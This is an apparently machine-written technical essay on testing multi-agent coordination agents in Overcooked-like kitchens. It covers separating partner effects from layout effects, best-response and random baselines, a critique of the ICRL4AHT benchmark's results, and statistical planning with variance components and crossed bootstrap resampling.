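The experiment varied the agent's control over its partner, not the layout. All five kitchens were at most 5×5 cells, and Mon-Williams and colleagues chose them because they encourage working together. According to the appendix, when the ego agent could act faster than about once every two timesteps, it settled on a policy that did not depend on its partner at all. A training kitchen where the agent can easily do everything alone may well have the same effect.

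In a crossed design, an agent trained in a kitchen where the partner hardly matters will show a small partner effect in that kitchen. In a new kitchen that requires teamwork, the partner effect may be large, which gives a strongly negative interaction. The agent may never have learned to pay attention to partners in any kitchen, but this wasn't visible in the familiar one. Including at least one familiar kitchen where the partner clearly matters makes this problem easier to detect.

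### Recipes and visibility

The standard kitchens have only one recipe, which also limits what an agent can learn about its partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* therefore uses a version of Counter Circuit with tomatoes as well as onions. It allows three recipes: one onion and two tomatoes, two onions and one tomato, or one of each. All three use both ingredients, so a single onion in the pot doesn't show which recipe the partner is making. The agent has to watch what goes into the pot next and which dispenser the partner visits.

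The paper does not compare this kitchen with its onion-only version, so it argues for multiple recipes without measuring their effect. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence by adding recipes to three older layouts. The differences between training methods grew substantially, and training with a larger population of partners clearly helped only in these kitchens. They advise designers to prioritize this kind of complexity.

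The larger differences may come partly from cooking skill, since more recipes also make the task harder for a cook working alone. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each agent's score by the score of a best response to the same partner. But an agent can still fall short of the best response because it cooks badly, so the remaining differences don't measure cooperation alone.

A partner's influence may also depend on how much the agent can see. The tomato kitchen paper measured how often self-play agents could see each other in Burrito with different fields of view. With a 3×3 window, the two players in the Forced Coordination layout never saw each other. With a 9×9 or 11×11 window, they saw each other most of the time in every layout, much as in a game with full visibility. The paper chose 7×7 as a compromise, arguing that a task with an almost invisible partner amounts to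 playing alone.

An agent can learn about a partner it cannot see from the results of the partner's actions. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained "blind" agents that could see only their own cell, their orientation and what they were holding. The agents' partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability, from always sensible to completely random. The agents were then tested with six new partners in each of five layouts. Blind agents that had a memory and had trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those that had trained with one partner. Agents without a memory delivered 1.08. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 suggests that varied training partners helped even though the agent never saw them, either by teaching it to judge a partner's reliability or by giving it practice in more situations.

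A tester who restricts the view should therefore use the same check as for any other layout to measure whether the partner matters. The restriction should be the same in the familiar and new environments. Otherwise the new environment changes both the map and the information available about the partner.

### Environments other than kitchens

The card game Hanabi has no map to rearrange, but it takes two to five players, so the obvious new environment is a game with a different number of players. This makes it harder to separate partner from environment, because each extra player is also an extra partner. A tester can first fill the added seats with familiar partners to measure the environment effect, then replace them with unfamiliar ones. In a simulated household, the natural equivalent of a new kitchen is a house the agent has never entered. For a smaller change, the tester can rearrange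 the furniture in a familiar house.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use a much broader definition in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*. In their setting, the task, the surroundings, the teammates and the opponents can all be new. For example, an agent trains by collecting apples alone or pears with a teammate, and then has to catch fish with strangers. They point out that research on ad hoc teamwork usually changes the teammates and keeps the task, while research on transferring whole teams usually keeps the teammates and changes the task. Their setting combines the two changes, so a low score could be due to the new surroundings or the new teammates, as it could in a new kitchen with a new partner, or to the new goal.

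A change in map size alone can cause this problem. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* includes a test on a mining game from Melting Pot. A player who mines iron alone earns 1 point, but two players who mine the same gold within three steps of each other earn 8 points each. Training on the full 27×27 map required too much memory, so the researchers trained on a 16×16 version and tested on the full one. The agent's field of view and actions stayed the same, so its policy could run on the larger map without modification.

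The agent was tested with three of Melting Pot's official bots (cooperator, defector and mixed) that it had not met in training. Its average score was 213.5, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for two rival methods. Because the map and the partners changed together, these scores don't show how much the larger map lowered any agent's score. Measuring that would take two more sets of games, one with the official bots on the small map and one with the training partners on the large map.

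## Choosing partners who can play in the test environments

A familiar partner is only useful for testing an agent in a new kitchen if the partner can cook there. Many trained partners can't, because they learned in a single kitchen. The two players share one score, so a tester can easily blame the ego agent for its partner's failure.

A best response shows how large this error is. Let B(p; m) = S(BR(p), p; m) be the score of the best response to partner p in kitchen m, which is the most that any teammate could earn with that partner there. The ego agent's shortfall is

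D(p; m) = B(p; m) − S(ego, p; m)

and the environment effect with partner p splits into two parts:

S(ego, p; m′) − S(ego, p; m) = [B(p; m′) − B(p; m)] − [D(p; m′) − D(p; m)]

Suppose the ego agent scores 200 in the old kitchen, where a best response would score 220, and 90 in the new kitchen, where a best response would score 110. Its score drops by 110 points, but its shortfall is 20 in both kitchens, so it plays as close to the limit as before. If a best response could still score 220 in the new kitchen, the shortfall would grow from 20 to 130, and the whole drop would be due to the ego agent.

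A fall in B may mean that the partner plays worse in the new kitchen or that everyone does. The tester can find out which by comparing B with the score of the best available pair in that kitchen. If that pair still earns 220, B fell because the partner plays worse there.

### Where partners come from

The easiest new partner to obtain is another seed of the ego agent's own algorithm. If the algorithm trains agents in one kitchen, the new seed will be as unprepared for other kitchens as the ego agent. Even in a kitchen where it can play, it may behave much like partners the ego agent has already trained with. Wang and colleagues compared two pools of self-play agents trained from different seeds, one of the kind FCP trains with and one of the kind researchers use as unseen test partners. The pools behaved similarly, so testing with such partners gives FCP an advantage over methods that never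 trained with self-play agents.

Training a separate set of partners in every test kitchen makes them competent, but it also changes the partners from one kitchen to the next. The same random seed may produce a partner that circles clockwise in one layout and counterclockwise in another. Wang and colleagues' toolkit suggests a partial solution, because it gives each partner its own reward function, which adds bonuses or penalties for particular events to the ordinary reward for soup. A tester could train a partner with the same reward function in two kitchens and treat the resulting policies as one partner with constant preferences. The two policies could still differ in skill, so each would need its own best response.

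A partner trained across many layouts, such as a CEC agent, can use the same policy in different kitchens, which makes it the most natural choice for a crossed design. However, people found CEC agents unusually adaptable, and a partner that adapts to everyone will make the partner effect look small. If the ego agent is also a CEC agent, the two may share habits learned from the same layout generator.

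Scripted partners that plan their own routes can work in any layout, and the tester knows exactly what rule they follow. Wang and colleagues point out that scripted partners take a lot of work to write and are hard to extend to complex games. A rule may also suit one kitchen but not another. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, includes an Overcooked partner that only fetches onions and puts them in pots. In Forced Coordination, where a barrier separates the onions from the pots, this partner is useful only if the tester has set it to leave onions on a counter.

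Models of human play have the opposite weakness. Most imitate games that Carroll and colleagues recorded in the five standard kitchens, so they have no human examples to follow in a kitchen that a program has just generated. For a foraging game, *JaxAHT* instead trains an agent with reinforcement learning while keeping it close to human behaviour, based on 1,299 games by 180 participants. Learning from reward as well may help an agent cope better with a new map, but the library's foraging tests don't measure this.

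Imitations can also mislead in familiar kitchens. Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their scores with people, then checked how well other partners reproduced the ranking. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partners with their own reward functions | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
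| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, so small differences in correlation mean little. The correlation of 0.10 for self-play agents is harder to dismiss. In Counter Circuit, COLE, a method that keeps adding new partners to its population, ranked first with self-play agents but fourth with people.

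Human partners can play in any kitchen, but they may compensate for an ego agent that can't. This was a weakness of the earlier trials with single-layout agents. People also learn the kitchen as they play, so if every participant plays with the familiar agent first and the new one second, the new agent benefits from a more practised partner. The order should therefore vary across participants.

### Five reference scores

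Whatever the source, a tester can find out what a partner contributes by recording five other scores in the same kitchen:

- the partner with its own copy
- the ego agent with its own copy
- a best response trained with that partner in that kitchen
- an agent that acts at random, with the partner
- an agent that never moves, with the partner

The following invented example has four kitchens. In each of them, the ego agent and the partner earn 40 points together.

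| Partner and copy | Ego and copy | Best response and partner | Random agent and partner | Motionless agent and partner | Likely explanation for the 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 180 | 50 | 0 | 0 | The partner can barely play here, and the ego agent does nearly as well as anyone could |
| 180 | 0 | 200 | 30 | 40 | The ego agent can't play here, and the partner earns the points alone |
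| 180 | 180 | 200 | 60 | 80 | Both can play here, but the ego agent gets in the partner's way |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | There is little to earn here |

In the third kitchen, the two players may have conflicting conventions, or the partner may put the ego agent in unfamiliar states. The fourth row would look the same if both players were weak in an easy kitchen, so interpreting it also requires the score of the best available pair.

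A low score with a copy of itself doesn't prove that a partner is weak. Two copies of the onion specialist would fill every pot and never serve a soup, yet either could form an excellent team with a different partner. The best response to the specialist would show this, because it would learn to serve the soups.

The random and motionless agents measure slightly different things. A random agent sometimes helps by accident, sometimes blocks a passage and sometimes presses a button that loses points. A motionless agent can't press the wrong button, but it may block a passage for the whole game. Testing it in several starting positions shows how much this affects the score.

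### Best responses are estimates

Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a game as large as Overcooked, so testers train an approximate one. *JaxAHT* trains a PPO agent for 10 million steps with each partner, pairs each agent with every partner, and takes the highest score for each partner. At that rate, testing 20 partners in 100 kitchens would need 2,000 best responses and 20 billion training steps. That is nearly seven times as many steps as a full CEC run, so most testers would have to use a sample of kitchens.

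Even these estimates can be too low. In the library's benchmark study, some agents scored higher with a partner than any of the supposed best responses had. *JaxAHT* attributes this to the agents' training with many partners, since a difficult partner may be hard to learn from when it is the only one. It raised its estimates to the best scores seen and suggests that future testers start from agents that already cooperate well.

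In a crossed design, the error matters most when it is larger in one kitchen than in the other. Suppose the true limit with a partner is 220 in both kitchens, but training reaches only 150 in the new one. The formula above then attributes the 70-point difference to the partner or the kitchen instead of the ego agent.

*JaxAHT* follows Wang and colleagues in dividing the ego agent's score by the best response's score, which can change conclusions about partners. Wang and colleagues split their test partners into a weaker and a stronger half and found that current methods came closer to the best response with the weaker half.

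Dividing by the best response corrects for a partner who does too little, but it doesn't correct for one who does too much. If a partner earns 180 with a motionless teammate and 200 with a best response, an ego agent that earns 185 gets 185/200 = 0.925. It has added only 5 of the 20 points that a teammate could add:

(185 − 180) / (200 − 180) = 0.25

When the two reference scores are very close, this second ratio becomes unstable, and it makes sense to replace the partner. A partner who can do everything produces a ceiling effect, where every ego agent scores well, while a partner with whom no agent can score produces a floor effect.

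### How ICRL4AHT works

Both effects are common in ICRL4AHT, the two-track benchmark by Jing and colleagues. It tests in-context reinforcement learning, in which a trained agent adapts by taking a record of its recent play as input, while its network stays fixed. In principle, such an agent could work out an unfamiliar partner's habits over a series of games.

The main experiments compare two such models. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to predict another agent's next action from the full history of that agent's training. If it has learned how that agent improved, it should improve in the same way with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) takes a sample of earlier play and predicts what the fully trained agent would do next.

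For each layout, Jing and colleagues took 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning, trained a new PPO agent with each one, and recorded the agent as it learned. This produced about 1.2 billion steps of play per layout, and they kept the 150 million that showed the best final scores and the clearest improvement.

The test partners are all scripted. They belong to four families, which the researchers ordered by how much each can do without help:

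- H1 looks up the current recipe and tries to follow it. It contributes the least on its own.
- H2 keeps to one part of the kitchen.
- H3 either fetches ingredients, or plates and serves soup, or switches between these jobs.
- H4 compares eight possible tasks by value and distance and does the most worthwhile one.

These partners calculate their routes from the map, so the same scripts can run in every kitchen. The reported scores are averages over five versions of each family, with 100 games per version.

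Jing and colleagues compared the actions that scripted and training partners chose in the same situations to show that the two groups differed. The groups typically disagreed more than half the time. This is good evidence that the scripted partners were new, but it doesn't show that they could play, because a partner who does nothing would also disagree with a good cook most of the time. H2 has a "lazy" mode that rarely acts, a "hoarder" mode that moves items around without finishing any task, and a "blocker" mode that stands in narrow passages. If the tested versions included these modes, even a best response to them might have earned very little.

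The benchmark includes a random agent, but Jing and colleagues report no best-response, motionless or self-play scores for the scripted partners. The random agent is therefore the only check on how much a partner can score on its own.

### Track 1: new partners in known layouts

Track 1 uses six layouts from OvercookedV2. Each cell gives the scores of AD, DPT and the random agent, in that order.

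| Layout | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 0 / 0 / −4.6 | 0 / 0 / −5.0 | 9.8 / 10.0 / 5.1 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 35.2 | 12.5 / 12.5 / 7.7 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 0 / 0 / −1.3 | 0 / 0 / −1.4 | 12.0 / 12.0 / 10.4 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 38.8 | 13.0 / 13.0 / 11.6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 10.0 / 9.7 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 40.0 | 12.5 / 12.5 / 12.4 |
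| Test-Time Wide | −18.0 / −23.4 / 0 | −3.6 / −11.1 / 0 | −3.5 / −19.8 / 0 | −6.3 / −9.3 / 0 | −7.9 / −15.9 / 0 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 12.0 / 12.0 / 10.9 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 38.9 | 13.0 / 13.0 / 12.4 |
| Demo Cook Wide | −3.2 / 1.0 / 0 | 3.5 / 9.4 / 0 | 10.9 / 14.8 / 0 | 10.8 / 11.5 / 0.8 | 5.5 / 9.1 / 0.2 |

Across all six layouts, AD averages 8.1, and DPT and the random agent both average 7.4. The paper's main text instead gives 9.1 for AD, 12.4 for DPT and 5.5 for the random agent. These figures match averages from single layouts, but they are attributed to the wrong agents. For example, the 12.4 given for DPT is the random agent's average in Demo Cook Simple.

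We can learn almost nothing about the models from four of the layouts: the two Grounded Coordination layouts, Test-Time Simple, and Demo Cook Simple. In these layouts, every pair that includes H4 scores close to 40, and no pair that includes H1 or H2 scores above zero. AD and DPT learn in quite different ways, but their scores there never differ by more than 0.2 points.

H4 evidently earns its two soups alone in these kitchens. A better teammate might not have added a third, because the games are short. Jing and colleagues equate 2,000 steps with about 20 games, which is about 100 steps per game. The PPO agents that supplied the training data also scored around 40, or two soups.

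In Grounded Coordination Simple, the models beat the random agent by 4.6 to 5.0 points with every partner. Pressing the button that displays the recipe deducts 5 points, so the lead probably comes from the random agent pressing it by accident about once per game while the models don't. In the Ring version, the models lead by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Because the lead barely changes with the partner in either version, it has little to do with cooperation.

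Demo Cook Wide is more informative. The random agent scores almost nothing with any partner, including H4, while DPT earns 9.4 with H2, 14.8 with H3 and 11.5 with H4. DPT must therefore be contributing to the score, even with partners unlike those it trained with.

In Test-Time Wide, both models score below zero with every partner. Jing and colleagues conclude that the models "actively interfere" with the partner. However, no partner earned anything there with a random agent, so the models had little to interfere with. The models may instead have helped to make soups but often chosen the wrong recipe, which carries a penalty. Such an agent is better at cooking than one that never delivers anything, even though it scores lower. Separate counts of correct and wrong deliveries would show whether this happened.

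This layout is also why the models don't beat the random agent overall. Without it, AD averages 11.3, DPT averages 12.0 and the random agent averages 8.9.

### Whether the models adapt to partners

Jing and colleagues' main finding is that scores stay flat as the models play more games with the same partner. The average score over the last 20 games is close to the average over the first 20. If a model were learning about its partner, its scores should have improved.

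Ceiling and floor effects weaken this evidence. A score that starts at 40 with H4 may have no room to rise, and a score that stays at 0 with H1 may reflect either a failure to adapt or a partner with whom nobody could score. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the two wide layouts, where scores were neither stuck at 0 nor close to 40.

An appendix reports another test, in familiar layouts, with trained partners that were new to the models. Scores were moderately better than with the scripted partners, but they still did not improve strongly over time. This supports the finding, because the result no longer depends on the scripts.

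Several changes to the models also failed to produce clear adaptation:

- **Longer records of play.** In Test-Time Wide, DPT improved from −15.9 with a record of 500 steps to −8.7 with 2,000, while AD went from −7.9 to −8.8.
- **The partner's actions as an extra input.** In the same layout, AD improved from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT from −15.9 to −11.8. The main text describes DPT's score with H1 as getting worse, but the table shows it rising from −23.4 to −14.5.
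- **A recurrent network for AD.** Its average changed by less than 1.5 points in each of the four layouts tested.
- **Larger models with more training.** Scores rose modestly, and the curves stayed flat.
- **Training to maximise reward.** A third model, AMAGO-Offline, learned from the same data but aimed for high scores instead of predicting actions. It averaged 8.3 on Track 1.

Some of these changes helped with what may have been a wrong-recipe problem, but they did not make the models improve from game to game. The evidence that these models do not adapt is fairly strong in the wide layouts and much weaker in the other four.

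### Track 2: new partners in new layouts

Track 2 has two pairs of layouts. In the first, models train in a version of Asymmetric Advantages where both cooks can see the recipe, then play in a version where only the cook on the right can. In the second, they train in a Cramped Room with the pot at the top and the serving point at the bottom, then play in one with the two swapped. The partners come from the same four scripted families as before, and each cell again lists AD, DPT and the random agent.

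| Test layout | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages, recipe on the right | −2.2 / 0 / 0 | −0.8 / 2.7 / 0 | 2.2 / 10.3 / 7.9 | 18.4 / 40.0 / 38.7 | 4.4 / 13.2 / 11.7 |
| Cramped Room, pot at the bottom | −0.3 / 0 / −1.0 | 0 / 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 / 0.1 | 3.3 / 2.3 / 17.9 | 0.8 / 0.6 / 4.3 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, DPT scores 40.0 with H4, but a random agent scores 38.7 with the same partner. H4 is therefore producing most of the reward, and DPT's score is not good evidence of generalisation. With H1, nearly every agent scores about zero, so those results can't separate a good model from a bad one either. AD's 18.4 with H4 is more informative because it is less than half the random agent's score.

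AD and DPT both get in the way in Cramped Room, where H4 earns 17.9 with a random agent but only 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT. Pairing H4 with a motionless agent would help explain why. If H4 also scored about 3 with that partner, the models might just be standing in front of the pot. If it scored 18 or more, they would have to be doing something more disruptive than standing still.

Over both layouts, the random agent has an average return of 8.0, compared with 6.9 for DPT, 3.4 for AMAGO-Offline and 2.6 for AD. The main text describes AD's and DPT's returns as near zero or negative in both layouts. That is correct for Cramped Room, but DPT averages 13.2 in Asymmetric Advantages.

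### Did the models memorise their layouts?

Jing and colleagues conclude from Track 2 that the models "rely heavily on memorizing spatial layout features". The Cramped Room scores fit this explanation, because an agent that had learned to carry onions to the top of the room would now carry them to the serving point and block a partner trying to deliver soup.

The two tracks can't establish it, though. Both use new partners, and they share no layouts. The results tables contain no scores for the two kitchens in which the Track 2 models trained, so we can't compare a model's scores in the old and new kitchens, even with the same partner. If AD had earned 40 with H4 in its training version of Cramped Room, moving the pot would have lowered its score by about 37 points. If it had earned 3 there, the move would have made no difference, and its low score would be due to playing with H4.

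Comparing the track averages doesn't solve this, because the six layouts in Track 1 are different kitchens with different difficulties. AD's average falls from 8.1 to 2.6 between the tracks, while the random agent's rises from 7.4 to 8.0 and DPT's barely changes. At most, this suggests that AD's performance suffers more than DPT's from whatever differs between the two sets.

The Asymmetric Advantages pair is also a poor test of spatial memory. Jing and colleagues describe the main change between the training and test versions as who can see the recipe, so routes that an agent memorised in training should still lead to the onions and pots. An agent that fails in the test version may be unable to infer the recipe from its partner's behaviour, which is a coordination problem.

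The first missing scores would be easy to obtain by running the finished models with the four scripted families in the two training kitchens, which requires no new training. These scores would give the environment effect with new partners.

The other missing combination, a familiar partner in a new layout, is harder to test. The appendix's extra tests don't cover it, because they use new trained partners in familiar layouts. Moving the 80 training partners to the new kitchen probably wouldn't work either, because each trained in only one layout.

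Scripted partners avoid this difficulty, and Jing and colleagues' software already supports them as training partners. A tester could train AD and DPT with some versions of H3 and H4 in the Cramped Room with the pot at the top, then test them with those same versions after the pot has moved. A version of H3 that only plates and serves soup would be especially useful, because it can't score unless its teammate fills the pot. Suppose the models filled the pot in the old kitchen but not in the new one, with the same partner. If a best response still succeeded in the new kitchen, the change of layout would be the cause of the failure.

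## How many partners and layouts a test needs

Running 1,000 games with one partner in one new kitchen gives a very precise average for that combination. But repeating games with the same partner and kitchen adds almost no evidence that an agent copes with new partners in new kitchens, because that claim covers partners and kitchens outside the test.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, explains that testing one animal 20 times with each of two calls gives a sample size of 1, not 20. Likewise, if 40 animals all hear the same two recordings, the result covers only those recordings, not the types of call they represent. In a coordination test, both the partners and the layouts are samples in this sense.

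The mistake can make weak evidence look strong. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found 63 that should have allowed for differences between individual stimuli, such as particular faces or words. They knew of no study in the field that had done so for both participants and stimuli. They reanalysed several datasets, and in most of them the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 percent.

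### The error in an average score

For one trained ego agent, the score in a single episode can be written as a sum:

score = mean + partner + layout + partner-by-layout + episode noise

The partner term is the difference between a partner's average score across layouts and the overall mean, and the layout term is the same difference for a layout, averaged across partners. The partner-by-layout term covers effects specific to a pairing, such as a partner who blocks the corridor in one kitchen layout. Episode noise is the variation between repeated games with the same partner and layout. Statisticians call this a crossed random-effects model. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) uses a model of this kind for film ratings, where each rating depends on both a customer and a film.

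Let sP, sL, sPL and sE be the standard deviations of the four varying terms. If the agent plays E episodes with each of P partners in each of L layouts, the variance of its average score is

sP²/P + sL²/L + sPL²/(PL) + sE²/(PLE)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary if the tester repeated the experiment with new partners and layouts of the same kinds. Only the last term contains E, so extra episodes can't reduce the other three.

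Here is an invented example in which the standard deviations are 30 points for partners, 40 for layouts, 20 for the interaction and 50 for episodes:

| Partners | Layouts | Episodes per pairing | Total games | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 5 | 100 | 4,000 | 21.05 |
| 8 | 5 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 21.04 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 80,000 | 11.36 |
| 8 | 100 | 5 | 4,000 | 11.39 |
| 20 | 32 | 5 | 3,200 | 9.82 |

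In the first row, the variance is 112.5 + 320 + 10 + 0.6 = 443.1, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from having only five layouts. Running ten times as many episodes makes almost no difference. Spreading the original 4,000 games over 100 layouts nearly halves the error. Most of the remaining error comes from having only eight partners, and even with unlimited layouts the error would be 10.6. The last row has the smallest error and uses the fewest games.

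Treating the 4,000 games in the first row as independent would give a standard error of about 1.1, roughly 19 times too small.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in tests of language-model agents. Such an agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The benchmarks' reliability at ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty came mainly from having too few scaffolds. In the larger of the study's two datasets, each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

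### Estimating the numbers in advance

A tester has to estimate the four standard deviations before using the formula to plan a test. In generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, a "G study" estimates how much each source contributes to the variation, and a "D study" uses those estimates to plan the measurement (NCME, *Introduction to Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

For Overcooked, the G study could be a pilot with ten partners, ten layouts and several episodes per pairing. The spread between episodes of the same pairing gives sE. The variance between the partners' average scores estimates sP² + sPL²/L + sE²/(LE), so subtracting the last two terms gives sP². The same calculation with layout averages gives sL².

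A very small pilot may be inconclusive. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to five language models, with four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.251. The 95 percent interval, which came from resampling the five models, ran from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could have been nearly useless or very good. A pilot with five partners could produce an interval just as wide.

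Scripted partners can play thousands of games, but a person may tire after a few. If a test has 40 layouts, each person could play four of them, with the assignments overlapping so that several people play every layout. This leaves the table of partners and layouts only partly filled, so the tester needs a different variance formula than for a complete one.

### Fixed and sampled layouts

The formula treats layouts as a sample from a larger collection, which isn't always right. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* defines conditions as random if any other set of the same size would have served as well, and fixed if the test already includes every condition the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, stresses that this is the investigator's decision, and that different investigators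 may choose different collections.

The five standard Overcooked layouts are best treated as a fixed list when the tester wants to compare an agent with earlier results on them. People made these layouts by hand to pose particular problems, so they are not a random sample of kitchens. When the layouts are fixed, the standard error no longer includes the layout term. In the example, with no extra games, it falls from 21.05 to √(112.5 + 10 + 0.6) = 11.1.

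In exchange, the claim becomes narrower. The tester can say how well the agent plays in those five kitchens with new partners of the kind tested, but not how well it would play in a sixth kitchen.

Generated layouts can support a broader claim, but only about kitchens that the same generator might produce. The 100 test kitchens from the CEC generator share five wall plans, so they aren't 100 independent examples of kitchen design. If, in the invented example, 900 of the layout variance of 1,600 comes from the wall plan and 700 from the placement of objects, then with eight partners and 100 kitchens the layout part of the variance would be 900/5 + 700/100 = 187 instead of 16. The standard error would be about 17.3 instead of 11.4. To support a claim about new wall plans, the tester needs more than five of them.

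Partners can come in groups too. The 20 scripted partners that Jing and colleagues tested came from only four families, so they aren't 20 independent ways of playing.

### Errors in the partner and environment effects

In a crossed design, some of the error cancels when cells are compared. If new and familiar partners play in the same five kitchens, an unusually hard kitchen lowers both averages, so its general difficulty drops out of the partner effect. That difficulty doesn't cancel in the environment effect, which compares different kitchens. With five new layouts, the standard error of the environment effect in the example is at least 40/√5 = 17.9, however many partners take part.

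In the interaction, the general effects of partners and layouts both cancel, but the partner-by-layout term doesn't. Suppose the tester has one familiar partner, one familiar kitchen, eight new partners and five new kitchens, and runs 100 games per pairing. With the same standard deviations, the variance of the interaction is

400/40 + 400/5 + 400/8 + episode noise = 140 + 33.8 = 173.8

With a standard error of about 13.2, the interaction of −20 in the earlier cooking example would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the tester couldn't be confident that the new kitchen made the partner problem worse.

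The number of episodes matters more here because the cell where everything is familiar contains only one pairing. That cell contributes 25 of the 33.8 points of episode noise. Running 1,000 games there instead of 100 would lower the overall standard error to 12.3, a small improvement that takes little effort.

### Training seeds

So far the ego agent has been a single trained agent. A claim about a training method also has to cover the agents it produces from other random seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and lists several reasons why training runs differ, including the network's random starting values and exploration.

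With S seeds, the variance also includes a term sS²/S and terms for how seeds interact with partners and layouts. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 25 points and those interactions are negligible. With eight partners, 100 layouts and 100 episodes per pairing, the method's standard error is 27.5 points with one seed and 15.3 with six.

Six seeds, eight partners and 100 layouts make 4,800 combinations. If the tester treated their scores as independent, the standard error would appear to be less than 1. The scores aren't independent, because each combination shares its seed, partner or layout with many others. More seeds make the test more informative about the training method, but can't make up for a shortage of partners or layouts.

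Cross-play makes it easy to miss how few training runs a test includes, since the same agents serve as ego agents and partners. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairings, but they come from only ten training runs. One bad run affects 18 of the 90 scores.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) evaluated agents on 100 held-out levels in each of four games, including a version of Overcooked. In the experiments that varied the number of training levels, they computed confidence intervals from ten independent training runs per condition (nine in one game). These intervals show how much the results vary between runs, but not how they would change with a different set of 100 test levels. Leaving out that variation probably matters little with 100 levels, but it would matter with five. Each run also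 had its own training levels, so the spread between runs combines the effects of the seed and the training levels.

### Resampling partners and layouts

A tester can use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval without estimating the four standard deviations. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new datasets from the original one and measures how much the result changes. Reinforcement learning researchers already use it, but often resample only the training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends resampling runs separately within each task. This keeps the list of tasks fixed, so it suits claims about those tasks.

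For a claim about new partners and layouts, the tester should resample both, as in Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap:

1. Put the average score of each pairing in a table, with a row for each partner and a column for each layout.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some partners appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw the columns independently in the same way.
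4. Average the scores where the drawn rows and columns meet.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), one participant is drawn twice and one test item three times, so every observation of that participant with that item appears six times. The same counting applies to partners and layouts.

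To get an interval for the partner effect, the tester recalculates the effect in each round, using the same drawn layouts for new and familiar partners. If the layouts are a fixed list, the tester redraws only the partners. For a claim about a training method, the tester also draws seeds. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the approach to any number of crossed factors.

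No bootstrap is exact for this kind of data. Owen shows that the pigeonhole method slightly overestimates the variance in large tables, which is a fairly safe error. In small tables, it can underestimate the variance. With eight partners and five layouts, his formula gives an expected standard error of about 19.5 in the invented example, while the true value is 21.05.

Five layouts are also too few to show how much kitchens vary. Similarly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* finds that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but suggests checking whether the data allow an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which needs fewer data points. With five layouts, it's safer to treat them as fixed and report each one's results separately.

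### What an average over layouts can hide

Even a precise average can hide opposite results. The DPT model and the random agent tied in Jing and colleagues' test of new partners in familiar layouts, but DPT's lead varied widely from one layout to another:

| Layout | DPT's lead over the random agent |
| --- | --- |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | +4.8 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | +1.4 |
| Test-Time Simple | +0.1 |
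| Test-Time Wide | −15.9 |
| Demo Cook Simple | +0.6 |
| Demo Cook Wide | +8.9 |

DPT led in five of the six layouts, by a total of 15.8 points, and trailed by 15.9 in the sixth. If these layouts were a random sample, a 95 percent t-interval for DPT's average lead would run from about −9 to +9, even before allowing for the choice of partners. The equal averages are therefore weak evidence that the two would do equally well in other kitchens. The spread that Jing and colleagues report beside each score for a partner family doesn't measure variation across layouts, only differences between versions of that family within one layout.

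Averages over partners can mislead in the same way, because in several of these layouts DPT scored most of its points in games with the most capable partner family.

Testers should publish the full partner-by-layout table, covering both familiar and new partners and layouts, with the number of episodes behind each score. If they tested several seeds, they should publish a table for each. They should also state what they resampled to compute any interval around an average, because an interval from resampling only partners doesn't account for new layouts.

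## Separating the effects of partner and environment diversity in training

A crossed test shows when an agent fails, but not which kind of training would have prevented the failure. An agent that does badly with new partners might improve most by practising on more layouts. Jha and colleagues make a similar argument, and their CEC agents worked better with new partners than FCP agents did.

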